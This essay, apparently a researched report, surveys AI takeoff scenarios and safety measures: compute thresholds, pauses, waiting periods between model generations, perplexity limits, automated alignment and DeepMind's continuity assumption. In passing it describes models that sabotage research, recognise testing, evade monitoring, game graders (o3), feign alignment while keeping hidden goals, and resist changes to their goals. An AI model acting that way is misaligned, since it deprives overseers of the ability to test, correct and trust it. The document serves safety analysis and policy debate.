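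A successor can also inherit traits that nobody sees in its training data. Researchers reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that they had trained a model on lists of numbers generated by another model that favoured owls. The newly trained model became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing* reports that this generally worked only if the two models had the same or closely matched base models. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Owain Evans, notes that developers routinely train cheaper models on the outputs of larger ones, so filtering out visibly bad outputs may not stop a misaligned larger model from passing on its traits.

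A successor built on a very different base model would probably not inherit traits, good or bad, in this hidden way, and tests on the old model would be much weaker evidence about the new one. Errors could also build up over several generations. If each generation had a 95% chance of preserving alignment and nobody corrected the failures, the chance of preserving it through ten generations would be about 60%. Recursive self-improvement could produce those generations quickly, leaving people less time to examine each one.

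### One system that keeps learning

An autonomous learner changes its own concepts and options after developers have tested it, so it may pass every test only because it has not yet had the idea that would make it behave differently. This is the distribution shift Byrnes means, and it is the hardest to study with current models because most of them retain little of what they learn after training.

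In the comments on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, one reader suggests that if each model is only about 10% more capable than the last, methods that align one should also work on the next. Byrnes replies that this applies only to gains from scaling. Experience with models that cannot learn autonomously would then be weak evidence of whether their alignment would survive gaining that ability.

That reply is convincing about the first autonomous learner, but later evidence could still help if the change were gradual. Agents with lasting memory already have a limited form of autonomous learning, and developers can test the same agent again after months of work. Byrnes expects the transition to take a couple of years, which would leave time for many such tests. If the whole change happened in one training run, developers might have no intermediate version to learn from.

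## What safety measures fit each account?

A safety measure can help only if it acts on what drives the capability gain. Limits on chips would not stop a method that runs on a gaming graphics card, and pre-release tests reveal little about a system that keeps learning afterwards.

### Counting chips

Compute is the easiest driver of capability gains to monitor. The largest training runs need hundreds of megawatts of power and chips from a few suppliers, so governments can find the data centres and estimate their capacity, often months before they open. Before a training run starts, developers also know roughly how much compute it will use, but they can't test the model's abilities until it exists.

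Some laws set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶.

Such thresholds work only while capability rises with training compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, which puts them below California's threshold, although some are probably more capable than any model that existed when the state passed the law. The law still places some duties on any company that has trained at least one model above the threshold.

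A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today will take about an eighth of that in two years. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more small developers. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, speaking personally, considers perplexity a better basis for limits than compute because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the current acceleration.

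Monitoring individual chips, by contrast, is meant to detect hidden compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports three bills on chips, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The 2025 version of one of them, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before being exported.

A government could also cap the compute that laboratories use. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step in capability needs several times more compute than the last, so American laboratories could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground to China than one might expect. For the same reason, a cap can do only so much for safety. If the largest data centres grow 3.3-fold a year, halving a developer's compute sets it back only about seven months of growth.

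### Would a pause store up a jump?

Some people object to pausing AI development because a pause could create a hardware overhang. If governments stopped large training runs for two years while factories kept making chips, the world's stock of chips would grow nearly sevenfold at the recent rate of about 2.6-fold a year. If researchers also kept finding better algorithms in small experiments, and efficiency doubled every eight months, effective compute would rise about 54-fold. The first developer to train a model after the pause could use that entire increase at once, without first training the intermediate models that might have revealed problems.

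But without the pause, developers would have reached the same effective compute by the same date, and probably sooner. The pause would make the last step bigger, but it would also give safety researchers two years before anyone takes it. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them, though growing use of existing models would keep up some of the demand.

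Governments could also end the pause gradually. If they let the largest permitted training run double every six months, the sevenfold gain in hardware would arrive over about a year and a half, although the gain from better algorithms would still come at once. The limit would need strict enforcement, because a developer who broke it would gain more the longer the limit had lasted. The risk of an overhang is therefore a good reason to plan how a pause ends and to restrict chip production or algorithm research as well as training, but a weaker reason not to pause.

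In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues for a broad pause. He would stop AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Dario Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely.

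### A wait before each new model joins the research

Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that capabilities must advance slowly enough for work on risk prevention to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

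The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using that model to help develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, which exempts safety work.

A compulsory wait between rounds suits the AI research loop because the loop produces separate models, so people can in principle test each one before it helps to build the next. The wait also sets a minimum length for each round, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time if rounds have a minimum length. With a 60-day wait, no company could complete more than about six rounds a year.

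Although the wait limits the number of rounds, it doesn't limit how much the model improves in each one. A company that could switch to a new model only a few times a year might save up improvements and make each successor much better than the last. Testers would then see fewer intermediate models. The wait also doesn't slow some loops, since an older model can still rewrite the software around itself or improve the training code.

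Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed waiting period in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the "extra year or two" he hopes for. The delay is short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

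Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days, and each one makes research 20% faster. If researchers have to wait 60 days before using a new model, they work at 83% of the speed it would allow and lose ten days of progress. If each new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose 30 days. The wait therefore slows research only a little at first, but slows it more as the feedback loop gets stronger.

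Besides slowing progress overall, the delay gives people time to test a model before anyone relies on it to train a successor. Sixty days could be enough to find out that the model sabotages research, but that requires good tests, and models increasingly recognise when people are testing them.

Outsiders also need some way to check that companies obey the rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can audit its 14-day wait, and that the company decides what counts as exempt safety work. The exemption is hard to avoid, because a ban on using the new model for alignment research would slow the work that the wait is meant to help. But some safety work, such as finding better ways to detect errors in a model's reasoning, could also improve capabilities. Apollo Research has called for reports to the government on how much of the research loop AI has taken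 over, according to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*. Such reports would give warning of full automation, but they would depend on each company's own records unless evaluators could inspect those records.

The international effects depend on what companies delay. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies released their models later, Chinese laboratories would also learn from them later, so the gap might not shrink. But later release does not slow progress inside the American companies, where the research loop runs.

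Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. If he is right, a wait of 60 to 90 days is useful mainly for giving people practice at inspecting each generation of AI.

### Limits based on perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to stop at each limit until they showed adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time.

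Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross certain levels until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The suggested yardstick for these levels is perplexity. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, one possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

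Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure of progress. It falls if a developer uses more chips, cleans its data or finds a better algorithm, whether a person or an AI found the improvement. A perplexity limit could therefore catch a discovery that a compute threshold would miss, provided the discovery improves prediction.

Jared Kaplan objects that such a limit would miss gains from reinforcement learning. It would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. IT之家 similarly reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

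His other objections concern how developers would respond. They could manipulate the measure once it became a target. They might also turn to reinforcement learning to compensate for the pretraining limit, and flawed rewards could then train models to maximise their scores instead of doing the task. The limit is meant to improve safety, but it could encourage the kind of training that made o3 more likely to produce whatever its grader rewarded.

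Pachocki had acknowledged several of the weaknesses himself, according to Mint's *Explained*. Labs use different test data, and nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach, because some text is unpredictable. Suppose that floor is 0.60 on OpenAI's data. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about 38% of the avoidable loss, and a further fall to 0.64 would remove 60% of what was left. Limits set at equal intervals of loss would then allow larger and larger gains in capability.

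Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the overall frontier for open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, the limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and companies subject to the limit would have a strong reason to speed up the remaining progress.

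Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability scores measured after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor. This is better than relying on loss alone, because different drivers of progress affect different measures. But it is harder to turn into a single limit that rival companies can agree on.

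### Why companies might not wait

A company that waits may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, analysed this problem in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, and each start causes expected damage *r* to both players. In another version, a second start adds no further risk, because self-improving AI is either catastrophic or harmless whoever starts it. One player's payoffs are:

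| Assumption about risk | Both start | Only you start | Only your rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, *r* = 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Risks add up, *r* = 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| A second start adds no risk, *r* = 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The first row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither started. This holds for any *r* between 0.5 and 1 when the risks are additive. In the second row, the danger is so great that starting harms even the player who does it, so neither has a reason to start.

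In the third row, the best choice is to hold back if the rival does, but if the rival starts, you may as well start too and collect the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two people who rent halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one lights them anyway, the other can't save the house by refusing. He suspects AI companies are drifting into this outcome out of habit, because they all expect everyone to keep pushing ahead.

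These cases call for different agreements. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by cheating, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. In the third row, neither side wants to be the only one to start, so credible evidence that the other is holding back might be enough. In the model, both players know and agree on *r*, which is not true in practice. A company that believes *r* is 0.25 will start regardless of what its rival does, expecting to benefit, so research that narrows the disagreement about risk could matter as much as a treaty.

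### Using AI to align AI

If AI speeds up capability research, it might also speed up alignment research. Many people at the leading companies hope that AI will eventually do most alignment work. Automating it would suit a fast research loop, because human researchers alone might have only weeks to study each generation of AI. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects AI to help, but doubts that the help will come fast enough to match a possible acceleration in pretraining.

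*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) examines this approach. One reason for concern is that alignment results are difficult to check. An AI that improves a training algorithm can measure the compute saved, but it may be unable to prove that it has made its successor trustworthy until that successor has the power to do harm. Training the AI to produce arguments that reviewers accept could teach it to be persuasive instead of correct, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

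Copies of one model may also miss the same flaws. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a certain flaw. If ten reviewers make independent mistakes, the chance that all of them miss it is about one in 170,000. If the ten are copies that always make the same mistakes, that chance is still 30%. Adding more AI reviewers therefore provides much less assurance than their number suggests, unless developers trained them differently or people can check a sample of their work.

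Conitzer makes a more basic objection to automating all of the research. Somebody has to align the AI that will do the alignment research, and if people then step back, everything that follows depends on whether they aligned that first system well enough. He considers this approach better than nothing if self-improvement is going to happen anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. His impression is that even its supporters do not feel ready for recursive self-improvement today.

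The argument is strong against a complete handover and weaker against partial automation, where people still choose the questions and can reject the answers. But partial automation can become a complete handover without anybody deciding that it should. Conitzer notes that a judge may hesitate to release a defendant whom an opaque program has labelled "high-risk". Reviewers would find it even harder to reject an AI system's argument that its successor is safe when the system has far more knowledge than they do.

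People also disagree about what they are preparing for. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The proposals ranged from fixing software security holes to ensuring the resulting AI would not fill the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a much better version of today's AI, others an AI that runs factories and robots but thinks in terms people can follow, and still others an AI whose concepts people could never grasp.

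Better computer security might be enough for the first outcome but not for the last, where people couldn't judge the AI's decisions even if it asked them. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. An automated alignment researcher would face the reverse problem of working out what people would want in situations they can't understand.

### Preparing for a method nobody has found

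Most of these measures would miss the small team in Steven Byrnes's scenario. Its training run of 2 × 10²² calculations would be 5,000 times smaller than California's threshold, and its ten H100 chips would not stand out in any inspection. The team might also have no earlier model to test, no long series of generations to slow down, and no language model whose perplexity anyone could compare.

On Byrnes's account, any warning would come at most a couple of years before superintelligence. Alignment researchers would therefore have to do most of their work beforehand and publish it, so that whoever discovered the new algorithm could use it. They would also have to guess what kind of algorithm it would be. Work based on the brain, such as Byrnes's own, is a reasonable choice if the algorithm resembles the brain but may be of little use otherwise.

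The prospects are better if automated researchers find the method inside a large company. Evaluators there could notice an unexplained jump in efficiency, and a waiting period could apply to the first system that used the new method. The waiting period would have to cover any system that greatly advances capability, whatever its size or design.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

In his 2022 essay *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares argues that most of the plans he reviews from other researchers do not address the sharp left turn. He presents many of the plans as imagined conversations and warns that he may be misrepresenting the researchers.

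One plan is to train a second system to report what the main one knows, so that developers can catch harmful intentions early and train them away. Soares objects that further training may not be able to correct the main system's new abilities quickly if they came from its own discoveries, the way much human knowledge came from culture rather than genes. He adds that the main system may invent concepts the second system can't interpret. He compares the second system to a brain scanner developed by studying vision in early mammals, which would be little use for reading a mathematician's thoughts about topology. A second system that kept up with the first would also need to be very capable, and developers would then have to keep it honest.

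Soares is more favourable to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but thinks it would solve the problem only under demanding conditions. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the turn, the system's design would have to let people direct it at a chosen goal, and people would have to understand the system well enough to do so. He also sees promise in John Wentworth's idea that very different minds form many of the same concepts because those concepts reflect the structure of the world. If so, researchers might still be able to find a concept such as human welfare in a system that had completely changed how it represents the world. He doubts that the idea is true to the extent required.

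*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 2* (2022), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, considers another approach, in which developers try to find a system that already pursues the intended goal before its capabilities take off. Such a system would have its own reason to preserve that goal as it learned, and could work with people to do so. The argument that capable systems resist changes to their goals usually counts against safety, but this plan relies on it. The plan is weakest at the selection stage, because a system that only appears to share the goal would preserve its real one just as carefully.

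Soares wrote before agents with lasting memory were common. Some practical measures now exist that don't require a full solution. Developers can keep a record of everything an agent stores, compare its behaviour with that of a fresh copy, and restore an earlier version if the two differ in a worrying way. They can also repeat safety tests after a set amount of learning instead of at fixed dates, since an agent may learn more in a busy week than in a quiet month. If many copies share one memory, developers should send new entries to a few of them first, because a harmful idea could otherwise reach all of them within minutes.

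These measures are easiest when the agent stores its knowledge as readable text. They are harder if it changes its own weights, because an inspector may not be able to tell a new skill from a new motive. Restoring an earlier version also discards useful knowledge, so a company will be reluctant to do it without clear evidence of a problem.

### Google DeepMind's bet on continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), explicitly depends on approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities will not jump far if inputs such as compute and research effort rise gradually. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, they would very probably have failed to foresee some major problem.

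The assumption lets them test their methods on each new model and correct mistakes as they appear. They can also plan for the capabilities that might arise in the next few increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later. If the first line of defence fails to produce an aligned model, monitoring and restricted access are meant to limit the harm.

Shah and colleagues consider a runaway feedback loop plausible and say that AI may have to take over more of the safety work to keep up. An accelerating research loop is compatible with their assumption, which does not require slow progress, but it could still make the plan fail in practice. If a step in capability that once took a year takes five weeks, a plan that covers the next three steps is out of date in less than four months.

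Ordinary growth in compute fits the assumption well. A sudden concentration of existing chips is also consistent with it, because the input jumps too, but it would skip the intermediate models the plan relies on. Byrnes's small-team scenario would contradict the assumption, since a few person-years of research would produce an enormous gain. A sharp left turn would also contradict it if a general way of thinking appeared abruptly during one training run, but might not if the turn took a couple of years.

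Their plan also leaves out goal drift (a change in what a system pursues over time) and new risks from superintelligence. An autonomous learner could therefore improve smoothly, as they assume, and still develop a problem the plan does not address.

| Driver | Warning sign | Useful measure | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute for a known method | Very large data centres and training runs | Compute thresholds and chip monitoring | Efficient models stay below the threshold |
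| Hardware overhang | Chips accumulate while limits hold back training | A gradual rise in the permitted size of training runs | One developer breaks the limit and jumps ahead |
| AI research loop | AI does more of the research, and new models arrive faster | A wait and thorough tests before each model helps to build the next | Older models keep the loop going, or the tests miss a problem |
| New method from a small team | A small system learns many skills from scratch | Alignment research done and published in advance | The method differs from what researchers prepared for |
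| Learning inside one system | Performance rises with no new training run | Repeated tests and control over the system's memory | The system changes faster than people can test it |
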